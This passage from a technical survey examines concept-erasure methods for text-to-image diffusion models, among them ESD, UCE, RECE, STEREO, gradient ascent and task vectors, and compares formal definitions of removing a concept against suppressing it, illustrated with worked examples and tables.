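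ESD first trains on noisy images of churches, because the copy being trained still draws churches when prompted to. As the erasure takes hold, the same prompt produces other images, and ESD trains on those. The 1,000 updates are spread over about 50 denoising steps, or around 20 images per step, and only the images from early in training are likely to be churches. Few updates therefore train the model directly on nearly finished images of churches.

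The standard version of concept ablation trains without pictures of the target. To erase Grumpy Cat, for example, it uses images that the model generated for "cat". Its effect on a half-finished picture of Grumpy Cat is therefore almost entirely a side effect of training on those cat images.

Kumari and colleagues also tested a variant that approximately reverses the KL divergence. It keeps the model-based loss but computes it on noisy images of the target. This variant did somewhat worse than the standard version on objects and characters, and marginally better on styles. After the standard version erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. The reversed version could remove such famous paintings without a separate edit. So the choice of training images can determine whether an edit extends to a prompt that doesn't name the target.

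Even this variant only trains the model to match the anchor prompt's prediction on a noisy Van Gogh, not to make Van Gogh's paintings improbable. If the image has little noise left, a sensible prediction for "painting" removes that noise and leaves a Van Gogh.

### Why the combined scores need not describe one distribution

Another problem is that even perfect training on every noisy image would not guarantee that ESD produces the distribution in its stated goal. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains this difficulty for diffusion models that combine several scores.

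A sampler that aims for $p_{\text{new}}$ needs, at each noise level, the score of a noisy version of $p_{\text{new}}$. To get it, one has to form the new distribution first and add noise afterwards. ESD's target comes from the opposite order, because the original model supplies scores for distributions that already contain noise, and ESD combines those:

$$\nabla\log\int \frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}}\,q(z_t\mid x)\,dx\;\;\neq\;\;\nabla\log\frac{p_t(z_t)}{p_t(c\mid z_t)^{\eta}}\qquad\text{in general}$$

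Here $q(z_t\mid x)$ describes the added noise, and the subscript $t$ marks distributions of noisy images. The two sides are equal when there is no noise.

In the three-class example, there is a noise level at which churches and barns are indistinguishable but dogs still stand out. Churches and barns together make up 30% of the original images, and "church" fits a randomly chosen building with probability 0.11/0.3, or about 0.37. Dividing by this probability gives buildings a weight of 0.3/0.37, or about 0.82, against 70 for dogs, so the buildings' share is 1.2%. But the goal distribution contains 2.9% buildings, and adding noise to it would not change that share. The combined score at this noise level therefore belongs to a different mixture from the one at zero noise.

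Du and colleagues demonstrate the error with products of simple two-dimensional distributions, where the usual reverse sampling visibly misses the correct result. They attribute the error to the sampler and correct it by adding Markov chain Monte Carlo steps at each noise level. These steps, which common image samplers omit, need only the score at that level, so they work even though the distributions at different noise levels don't form a single diffusion process.

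Ordinary guidance has the same flaw. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that the guided prediction is exactly the score of a reweighted distribution at any single noise level, but generally not the score of the distribution the sampler follows. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a simple Gaussian case in which Bradley and Nakkiran proved that guided sampling does not produce the distribution it nominally targets. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), they also showed that two standard samplers produce different distributions from the same guided model.

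The shares in the three-class table are therefore a training target, and the formula does not show how often an ESD model will draw a church. Concept ablation avoids this problem during training because its target is the prediction for a single prompt, but the problem returns when a user samples the edited model with guidance.

### What the losses imply about removal

Read literally, both training objectives teach avoidance. They specify a new response to the target's name, and a model could give that response while keeping everything it needs to draw the concept. Lu and colleagues class ESD as avoidance and report that it moves the images for the target prompt towards those the model draws without a prompt. They also write in the preprint that ESD fine-tunes the model to "minimize the likelihood" of the concept, but this describes the loss accurately only if it means the likelihood under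 the target prompt.

But the loss does not determine every effect of training, because the same weights produce both the prompted and the null predictions. In ESD-x, the two predictions are closely linked because even the null prompt includes the start token that begins every encoded prompt. In ESD-u, both predictions depend on the layers that process shapes and textures. Churches may therefore become rarer under the null prompt, even though no term in the loss trains the model to do this. Training may also fall short of its target, as it did when ESD erased "church".

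Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, tried to make erasure independent of the concept's name. After ESD had erased Pikachu, an image editor built on the erased model could still add sunglasses to a picture of the character, because the instruction "Add sunglasses" did not mention Pikachu. Their method, ACE, therefore adds a loss on the null prediction, with this target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)+\eta_u\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

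The sign is the opposite of ESD's, so this loss pulls the null prediction towards Pikachu. That shift moves guided sampling away from Pikachu, whatever the prompt, because guidance at a scale of 7.5 subtracts 6.5 times the null prediction. With $\eta_u = 1$, the null target would equal the original model's prediction for "Pikachu", and unprompted sampling would produce the character far more often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add a correction to limit it.

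ACE's design shows that an edit can suppress a concept under every prompt while making it more likely without a prompt, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues define as destruction. ESD's loss is the same whether the null prompt yields fewer churches than before, as many or more, so only measurements on the erased model can show which has happened.

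## What does UCE change, and which methods lower the likelihood itself?

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a formula that computes new cross-attention weights in less than a minute, without training. The formula shows that UCE changes how text reaches the image generator but leaves the generator able to draw the concept. Two other methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, use images of the concept and aim to lower the likelihood the model assigns to them. Only task vectors do this without a prompt.

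### The least-squares edit

UCE changes only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The developer supplies a text vector $c_i$ for each target concept, a vector $c_i^*$ for its anchor, and vectors $c_j$ for concepts to preserve. The anchor might be "art" for an artist's name, while Gandikota and colleagues use the null prompt for nudity. If a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the anchor's last token.

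For each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{i}\big\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{j}\big\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2$$

The erase term, on the left, is zero when the target's vector gives the output that the anchor's vector used to give. The preserve term is zero when the other concepts' outputs stay the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

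$$W=W_{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the vectors $c_i$ and $c_j$ together span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To ensure this, UCE also preserves a vector along each coordinate axis. These extra terms, weighted by $\lambda$, add $\lambda I$ inside both brackets and pull the new matrix towards the old one.

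UCE does well on the standard test. On the ten object classes that the ESD paper used, a classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of images on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. The classifier recognised the other classes in 79.8% of images, slightly above the original model's 78.2%. UCE could also erase 100 artists at once with little harm to other images, but when it erased 500, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

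### A two-dimensional case

Suppose text vectors have only two numbers and the old matrix is the identity, so it leaves each vector unchanged. Let "church" be (1,0) and "barn" be (0,1). The edit redirects "church" to "barn" and preserves a third word, "village", whose vector (1,1) is the sum of the two.

After the edit, "church" gives (0,1). The output for "village" must still be (1,1), and because the matrix is linear, this output is the sum of the outputs for "church" and "barn". So "barn" has to give (1,0), the old output for "church". The formula confirms this:

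$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix swaps the two axes, so the prompt "church" produces a barn and "barn" produces a church. A tester who types "church" records a successful erasure, although the edit has removed nothing and only changed which word produces a church.

Other choices of what to preserve lead to different results:

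| Besides redirecting "church", the edit | Output for "church" | Output for "barn" | Vector that gives the old church output |
|---|---|---|---|
| preserves "village" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| preserves "barn" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | none |
| preserves both axes with weight 0.1 | (0.09, 0.91) | (0, 1) | (11, −10) |

Preserving "barn" makes the edit many-to-one, so "church" and "barn" now share an output and no text vector can produce (1,0) any more. As a side effect, the output for "village" changes from (1,1) to (0,2). But the later layers of the network have not changed, so they would still respond to (1,0) as before if a tester supplied it directly, and they could still finish a half-drawn church.

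The last row is closest to what UCE does in practice, because UCE has extra terms for the coordinate axes. Some input vector still produces the old church output, but it is far from the vectors of both words. A user is unlikely to reach that vector by typing, but a tester who optimises the input vector directly could find it.

### Why the image generator keeps its knowledge

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes the solution with $W_{\text{old}}$ in front, as above. The remaining factor, $R$, depends only on the text vectors and is the same for every layer, so $W = W_{\text{old}}R$ for every key and value matrix. Given a text vector $e$, the edited model therefore computes exactly what the original model computes given $Re$.

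A developer could get the same result by inserting $R$ between the text encoder and the generator and leaving all the generator's weights unchanged, so the network that draws churches is still there. If $R$ is invertible, multiplying every text vector, including those of the null prompt, by $R^{-1}$ makes the edited model draw the same pictures as the original from the same starting noise. This follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on how well any probe works.

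For a single target $c$ with anchor $c^*$, the formula also gives the side effects on any other text vector $e$:

$$We=W_{\text{old}}e+\big(c^{\top}B^{-1}e\big)\,W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$$

where $B$ is the matrix that UCE inverts. The change is larger when $e$ overlaps with the target and when the anchor is far from the target. Experiments by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, fit this. They kept the erasure algorithm fixed on ten concepts and changed only the type of anchor. Distant, unrelated anchors suppressed the target more strongly than anchors that overlapped with it, but did the most damage to other concepts.

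The null prompt's vectors also pass through $R$, so the model's prediction for that prompt may shift as a side effect. The objective explicitly constrains this prediction only if the developer puts the null prompt on the preserve list. UCE then tries to keep the prediction unchanged, whereas making churches rarer without a prompt would require changing it.

These conclusions may extend beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4, because *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

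### Finding the new address and erasing it again

Gong and colleagues' method, RECE, treats the moved address as a flaw to repair. When they gave a UCE model the word "nudity", it drew landscapes and other unrelated pictures. They then looked for a text vector $c'$ that would give the edited matrices the same outputs as "nudity" gave the old ones:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_{l}\big\|W_{l}\,c'-W_{l,\text{old}}\,c\big\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2$$

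The sum runs over the key and value matrices of all layers. This problem also has a closed-form solution, and with it the edited model drew nude images again. Gong and colleagues call the solution without the penalty the "actual representation" of the concept in the edited model. In the two-dimensional example with the swapped axes, this solution is (0,1).

RECE erases $c'$ with UCE's formula, finds the next $c'$ and repeats. It does three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles, which takes about three seconds. The penalty on the length of $c'$ limits the damage, because a very short $c'$ hardly changes the matrices. Without the penalty, the second edit made the model much worse at drawing unrelated things. On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

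Each round of RECE only multiplies the old matrices by another common factor. The result is still the original generator with a linear map in front of it, and unless that map becomes many-to-one, some vector will still retrieve the concept. RECE can make that vector harder to find, but it does not change the layers that generate the image. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also applies closed-form updates repeatedly, to obtain sparse matrices.

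Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, search for addresses more thoroughly and then fine-tune the model. STEREO's first stage alternates between erasing the concept and optimising a text embedding that brings it back. It keeps the embeddings and discards the repeatedly edited model. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once, so the damage from the earlier edits does not accumulate. It uses a composed noise prediction of this kind:

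$$\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+\sum_j\eta_j\big[\epsilon(z_t,p_j)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The weight $\eta_j$ is positive for an anchor concept and negative for the embeddings from the first stage. This extends ESD's negative guidance from one name to many embeddings. The null prediction is again the reference point, and no part of this method makes churches less likely under it.

STEREO falls between UCE and the methods that train on the concept's images. Its objective still targets text embeddings, but the more of them it covers, the closer it comes to suppressing the concept under every prompt. Fine-tuning can also change how the network processes images, which UCE cannot do. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that STEREO is generally more robust to attacks than methods not designed for robustness, but significantly worse at preserving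 other concepts.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It takes images of the target concept, adds noise, and changes the weights so that the noise prediction gets worse:

$$L_{\text{GA}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\big\|^2$$

Lu and colleagues trained on 500 images per concept, generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained for 60 steps on most concepts and 10 steps on two others. Training has to stop early because this loss has no minimum. The prediction can always get worse, and if training continues, the model eventually fails at everything.

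Gradient ascent trains on pictures of churches throughout, while ESD soon trains mostly on replacement images. Some of the church pictures have so little noise that the church is already visible. Gradient ascent is therefore more likely to affect the layers that process churches as images.

Even so, it does not directly target the unconditional likelihood, which Lu and colleagues use in their final definition of destruction. In their preprint, they pair each training image with its text prompt, so the loss applies to the prediction for that prompt. The null prediction changes only through the shared weights, though this change may be large, because the caption adds little information when a church is already visible. If the training sometimes dropped the captions, as Stable Diffusion's own training did, the loss would also act directly on the null prediction.

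A worse prediction also doesn't necessarily mean a lower likelihood. The weighted denoising loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, and raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. Gradient ascent on this loss may well make churches less likely, but it isn't guaranteed to. Lu and colleagues base their case for calling the result destruction on how the edited models behave.

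### Task vectors

The task-vector method first makes the model better at the concept it is going to erase. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, fine-tuned the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 1,000 steps on 30 images of the target, half of them generated and half from the web. The caption was always the empty string. They then subtracted the resulting change in the weights from the original weights:

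$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{\text{erased}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\alpha\tau$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The fine-tuning uses empty captions, so it acts directly on the null prediction and makes churches more likely without a prompt. Subtracting the change is meant to make them less likely.

If the fine-tuning were a single small gradient step, $\tau$ would be a negative multiple of the gradient of the null-prompt denoising loss, and subtracting $\tau$ would be exactly a step of gradient ascent on that loss. After 1,000 steps this holds only approximately, because the loss may curve differently in the opposite direction. The method has no term that measures the erased model's null prediction, so that prediction also needs to be checked afterwards.

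Pham and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that draws handwritten digits from prompts of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 from one copy with a task vector and, for comparison, fine-tuned another to draw other digits when given the prompt for 0. Both edits worked on that prompt, with recognition rates for 0 of 0.4% and 1.4%. They then tried all 390,625 prompts on a grid with five values for each number. Some prompts made the fine-tuned copy very likely to draw a 0, while the task-vector copy was much less likely to do so.

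In a large model, $\alpha$ is hard to choose because a low value leaves the model able to generate the concept, while a high value damages everything else. Pham and colleagues first collected 100 varied word embeddings that made the original model draw the target, so that they could raise $\alpha$ until neither these embeddings nor the concept's name produced an image close to the concept by CLIP similarity. With fewer than five embeddings, a low $\alpha$ seemed sufficient, but a newly optimised embedding could still recover the concept. They also found that leaving some blocks of the network unedited reduced the damage to unrelated concepts.

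On the standard test, task vectors did worse than the methods that redirect a prompt. When Pham and colleagues asked for ten objects by name, a classifier recognised them in 10.8% of the task-vector models' images, against 2.9% for UCE and 0.2% for ESD, although task vectors were far more resistant to optimised embeddings. We would expect this kind of result if task vectors destroyed the knowledge, as in the earlier worked example, but an edit that was too weak could also produce the 10.8%.

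### What each objective constrains

*Erasing Concepts* (Bui, 2025) divides methods into attention-based ones, which change how the model projects text embeddings, and output-based ones, which train the model's output. These categories do not distinguish methods that aim at avoidance from those that aim at destruction, since ESD and gradient ascent are both output-based. The table therefore lists separately which layers each method changes, what its objective targets, and what the objective implies for the null prompt.

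| Method | Layers it changes | What the objective targets | Constraint on the null prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | Noise prediction for the target's name | None |
| ESD-u | Layers outside cross-attention | Noise prediction for the target's name | None |
| Concept ablation | Text embedding, cross-attention or the whole denoising network | Noise prediction for the target's name, matched to an anchor's | None |
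| UCE | Key and value matrices | Keys and values for the target's name | Stays the same if on the preserve list |
| RECE | Key and value matrices | Keys and values for the name and for its new addresses | Stays the same if on the preserve list |
| STEREO | Denoising network | Noise prediction, steered away from many embeddings of the target | None; serves as the reference point |
| Gradient ascent | Denoising network | Denoising loss on captioned images of the target | None, unless training drops some captions |
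| Task vectors | Denoising network, or selected blocks of it | Denoising loss on uncaptioned images of the target, then a reversed weight change | Indirect: fine-tuning trains it towards the target, and subtraction reverses the change |

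## How can removal of a concept be defined?

Whether an erased model has lost a concept depends partly on what counts as losing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that researchers often treat as one. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, while suppression makes particular content less likely in its outputs. After suppression, a model can still hold information that its outputs never show. Removal may not prevent an output either, since a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman can still draw something like him by generalising from the remaining data. The paper classes most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression.

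Researchers have proposed definitions of both kinds. The weakest covers a short list of prompts, and the strongest compares the erased model with one trained without the concept's data. This ranking is rough, because a model can meet a strong definition and fail a weaker one.

### Suppression on a list of prompts

The weakest definition takes a list of prompts $C_e$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and requires

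$$P_\theta(\text{church}\mid c)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every prompt } c \text{ in } C_e$$

The standard test checks a version of this, usually averaged over the list of prompts. Prompts outside the list can still produce the concept. For example, "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style after concept ablation was used to erase it. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) reports the same failure for another method, SPM, on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

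Fuchi and Takagi also ask what the model should draw instead. They argue that if a developer erases Elon Musk, "a photo of Elon Musk" should ideally show some other person. One part of their EraseEval score therefore compares captions of the images that the original and erased models make from the same prompt, and is zero if the concept still appears. Another part uses prompts written by a language model to suggest the concept without naming it. The score is the geometric mean of four parts, so a zero on any part makes the total zero. This test is more demanding, but it still covers only a sample of prompts.

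### Conditional redaction

Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, specify the replacement exactly. Their definition pairs each prompt $c$ on a redaction list $C_\Omega$ with a harmless reference prompt $\hat c$, and requires

$$p_{\text{new}}(x\mid c)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{old}}(x\mid \hat c) & \text{if } c \text{ is in } C_\Omega\\ p_{\text{old}}(x\mid c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

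The second line preserves everything else the model can do, but it also preserves the target concept under every unlisted prompt. The null prompt is normally unlisted, so an edited model that meets this definition generates churches without a prompt exactly as often as before. The formula in effect defines avoidance of the concept rather than its removal. Kong and Chaudhuri acknowledge a related gap in their solution, which does not address the violent images that the prompt "a day in the park" might very occasionally produce.

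They met the definition exactly on a small GAN that generates handwritten digits. A GAN draws an image in one pass instead of by repeated denoising. They changed one matrix so that the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 produced 9, 8, 7 and 6. The rest of the network stayed the same, so it would still draw a 0 if it received the old internal vector for the label 0.

Larger models meet the definition only approximately. Kong and Chaudhuri redacted words such as "blue" from a text-to-image GAN trained on bird photographs, then searched for altered prompts whose images matched the original caption better than the replacement caption. The search succeeded in 36% to 66% of cases, depending on the redacted words. Such a prompt violates the definition only if it is on the redaction list.

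### Suppression for every prompt

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, drop the list and require that no prompt at all produces the concept. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, allow a small failure rate. In their definition of $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning,

$$P_\theta(\text{church}\mid c)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all prompts } c$$

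This limits the worst prompt, while a low average may hide it. Meng and colleagues write the overall probability of the concept as a weighted average over prompts:

$$P_\theta(\text{church})=\sum_c p(c)\,P_\theta(\text{church}\mid c)\;\le\;\max_c P_\theta(\text{church}\mid c)$$

If one prompt in a million always produces a church, the others never do, and users choose among them evenly, the average probability of producing a church is one in a million, but the maximum for any prompt is 1. Dark Miner is meant to lower the maximum. It searches for the embedding most likely to produce the erased concept, trains the model to treat that embedding like "a photo", and repeats the search because a different embedding is then the most likely to produce the concept.

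Whether a model meets the definition can depend on what "all prompts" includes. Wang and colleagues consider text, whereas Dark Miner also searches embeddings that may not correspond to any text. In the two-dimensional UCE example, the vector (11, −10) still gave the old church output. If no phrase has that vector, the model could meet the definition for text prompts but not for embeddings.

The definition also applies to the empty prompt, so it limits how often the model draws churches unprompted and comes close to what Lu and colleagues call destruction. But the original model may already meet this limit without any change. If it draws Grumpy Cat in one in a million images generated from the empty prompt, it is already within a 1% tolerance for that prompt.

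The definition also assumes a fixed sampling procedure. Kong and Chaudhuri point out that someone might recover the original score from an ESD model. If ESD has trained perfectly at its standard strength and left the null prediction unchanged, rearranging its training target gives

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)=2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$$

Both terms on the right-hand side come from the erased model, so anyone with its weights can compute the original prediction and generate images of churches, even if the usual sampler never produces them.

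Lu and colleagues describe a still stricter ideal, in which the model does not generate the concept "under any circumstances" and retains no knowledge of it. Taken literally, the first condition rules out any competent denoiser, because such a model will restore a lightly noised photograph of a church whether or not it has learned what a church is. The second condition has no formula, and the remaining definitions can be read as attempts to supply one.

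### A distribution without the concept

Another definition specifies the whole distribution of images the model should produce. *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2022) divides all possible images into a forbidden set and the rest. The new model should assign zero likelihood to the forbidden set and keep the relative frequencies of all other images.

Few concepts have such sharp edges, so a softer version uses the probability $p(c\mid x)$ that image $x$ shows the concept. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, aim for

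$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\big(1-p(c\mid x)\big)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the original distribution conditioned on the concept's absence. Larger values suppress the concept more strongly. ESD's stated goal looks similar but divides by $p(c\mid x)$ instead. *ContrastiveCFG* (2024) sets the two formulas side by side and attributes the one with the complement to the method of *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024). In the earlier three-class example, where "church" fits churches, barns and dogs with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, they lead to very different models:

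| Share without a prompt | Church | Barn | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| ESD's stated goal, $\eta=1$ | 0.15% | 2.8% | 97.1% |
| Concept's absence, $\lambda=1$ | 1.1% | 20.4% | 78.5% |
| Concept's absence, $\lambda=3$ | 0.01% | 17.7% | 82.3% |

Barns survive in the last two rows because the push away from "church" depends on how church-like the image is. The gradient of $\log(1-p(c\mid x))$ equals ESD's repulsive direction multiplied by the odds $p(c\mid x)/(1-p(c\mid x))$. These odds are 9 for a church, 1/9 for a barn and 1/99 for a dog, whereas ESD gives the direction the same weight for every image.

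A system can match this distribution without changing the model's weights. Takagi and Sugiyama generate many images in parallel, train a small classifier during sampling to estimate $p(c\mid x)$, and use its estimates to reweight and resample the images. With enough parallel samples, the result approaches the target distribution, but the diffusion model retains all its original knowledge.

The definition also does not cover prompts. An edit could correct the null prediction without changing the prediction for "church". At a guidance scale of 1, which uses only the prompted prediction, the prompt "church" would then produce churches as before.

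### No likely starting noise

Rusanovsky and colleagues define forgetting through the starting noise, or seed. An erased model should have no seed that is both likely under the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler draws and able to produce a good image of the concept:

$$\text{there is no likely } z_T\sim\mathcal N(0,I)\ \text{ with }\ G_\theta(z_T,c)\approx x\ \text{ for an image } x \text{ of the concept}$$

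Here $G_\theta$ is the complete sampling process. Forgetting an image, such as one particular photograph of a church, is different from forgetting the concept, which means that no likely seed produces an image of a church.

For a given prompt, this is stricter than requiring a low failure rate, because a single likely seed that produces the concept violates it. A model that draws a church once in a billion attempts has such a seed, even though its failure rate is within almost any tolerance $\varepsilon$.

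To turn the criterion into a number, Rusanovsky and colleagues use inversion to recover seeds for a set $E$ of concept images and a reference set $R$ of other images. They compute each seed's negative log-likelihood (NLL), then compare the values for each set with those of genuine Gaussian noise $\mathcal N$. The comparison uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least average shift that turns one distribution into another:

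$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

A high ratio indicates forgetting. A ratio near 1 means that the seeds for churches are about as ordinary as the seeds for other pictures. A separate measurement gives how accurately each seed reproduces its image.

A model that never saw the concept can still fail this criterion. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory as the ability to generate an image, whether that ability comes from training on the image or from generalisation. A model that can reproduce unfamiliar photographs from likely seeds would therefore count as remembering churches it had never seen in training.

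### Equivalence to retraining without the data

The definitions from machine unlearning start from the data. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full data set, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the rest. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P\big(U(A(D),D_r,D_f)\in T\big)=P\big(A(D_r)\in T\big)$$

This is the form given in *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025). It compares probabilities because training is random, and two runs on the same images end with different weights. The approximate version, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, allows a margin:

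$$P\big(A(D_r)\in T\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(U(A(D),D_r,D_f)\in T\big)+\delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. This $\varepsilon$ limits a ratio and is not a rate of drawing churches. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.11. If 10% of retraining runs produce a model that can draw a passable church, then between about 9% and 11% of unlearning runs must do so too.

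*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) requires such a guarantee for every possible data set and every removed sample. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a NeurIPS competition, fixes the data and the forget set, and compares distributions over the model's parameters. A guarantee about parameters is very strong because it also covers anything computed from them. The same margins would apply to results from prompts, partial images, further training and any future probes.

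A model retrained without examples of a concept may still produce it. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) illustrate this with a model that fits a single bell curve to numbers from a standard normal distribution. They forbid values beyond ±1.5, delete them from the training data and fit the curve again. The new curve is narrower but still extends well past ±1.5. With unlimited data, the share of forbidden values in the model's output would fall from 13.4% to about 4.3%.

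Some papers state the retraining definition but train for a different objective. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as making a model behave as if its training data had not included the forget set. Its method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on prompts that elicit the concept, and rewards images in which a classifier does not detect it. The reward encourages the model to suppress the concept on those prompts, but does not compare it with a retrained model.

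### Resistance to relearning

A definition can also refer to what happens when training continues. Let $N_\tau(\theta)$ be the number of church pictures a model needs before it draws recognisable churches in a share $\tau$ of its responses to "church". Removal could then require

$$N_\tau(\theta_{\text{erased}})\;\ge\;N_\tau(\theta_{\text{never-trained}})$$

or something close to it. Equivalence to retraining at the level of parameters already implies equal relearning on average, apart from the allowed margin, so this condition is logically weaker. It is easier to test in one respect, because it compares learning speeds instead of whole distributions of models, though it still needs a never-trained model for comparison.

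Slow relearning does not prove that the concept is gone. A developer could alter a model's weights so that further training teaches it little of anything, while it keeps all its knowledge of churches. Wang and colleagues mention meta-unlearning, a 2025 method designed to prevent models from relearning erased concepts. A model never trained on churches could still learn about them like anything else, so this goal goes beyond imitating such a model.

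### Three imaginary models

Three imaginary models help test these definitions. The first is the original model with a filter that discards any image of a church and has the model generate another. The second has random weights and produces only noise. The third was trained on images of halls, towers, stained glass and crosses but none of churches, so a sufficiently detailed description can make it combine these into a church.

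The filtered model should not meet any definition of removal, because its weights have not changed. The random model contains no knowledge of churches, but it should not count as a case of successfully erasing one concept. The composing model should meet a definition of removal but not a definition of suppression.

| Definition | Output filter | Random weights | Composes churches |
|---|---|---|---|
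| List of prompts | Passes | Passes | Passes if the list only names churches |
| Conditional redaction | Fails, but a prompt filter could pass | Fails | Fails |
| Every prompt | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Distribution without the concept | Passes | Fails | May come close |
| No likely starting noise | Fails | Probably fails on the ratio | Probably fails |
| Retraining with the original algorithm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
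| Relearning | Fails | Passes | Passes |

A filter can satisfy a definition based only on outputs. A filter that discards every image of a church and draws again gives exactly the model's original distribution without churches, provided its detector makes no mistakes. Kong and Chaudhuri add a separate condition to exclude external filters, because a filter that replaced "church" with "barn" in every prompt would satisfy their formula. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must recognise Spiderman to block him, so the complete system may need the information that a developer wants to remove. Excluding external filters doesn't solve the whole problem, because the bypassed pathway described earlier amounts to a filter inside the network.

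The random model shows why a definition of erasure needs a second condition, about what the model keeps. Wang and colleagues provide one. They take the average cross-attention activation $\Phi(p)$ that a prompt $p$ produces at a chosen layer, and require it to change little for prompts about other concepts:

$$\mathbb E_{p}\,\big\|\Phi_{\text{erased}}(p)-\Phi_{\text{original}}(p)\big\|<\gamma$$

They also prove, under certain assumptions, that robust unlearning and perfect preservation are incompatible when the concepts' activations overlap.

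The seed criterion can also give the wrong result for the random model, but in the opposite direction. Random weights process churches and other photographs alike, so the relative distance should be near 1, the value that indicates memory. In the extreme case, the network always predicts zero noise, and a deterministic sampler only rescales its starting point. Any church photograph with its values scaled down is then a seed that reproduces the photograph perfectly, even though the network contains no information about churches.

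Random weights also satisfy some versions of the retraining definition. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) compares the unlearned model with the output of a certifying algorithm, but requires only that some such algorithm exists. A procedure that discards the model and returns random weights can therefore serve as its own certifying algorithm. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure", which rules out this case only if "suitable" is taken to exclude it.

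The composing model matters most to the dispute between avoidance and destruction. It fails the test of suppression for every prompt, even though no picture of a church has ever affected its weights. So drawing a church from a long description does not by itself show that an erased model kept something it had learned from churches.

### Where a concept ends

Of these definitions, only equivalence to retraining with the original algorithm classifies all three models correctly. But applying it first requires deciding which images belong in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman should include removing photographs of people in Halloween costumes. A broad choice might delete comic books, spiders and everything red and blue, while a narrow one leaves him in the data. Similarly, CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed images but can still draw Mickey Mouse,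 because its data include personal photographs of the character.

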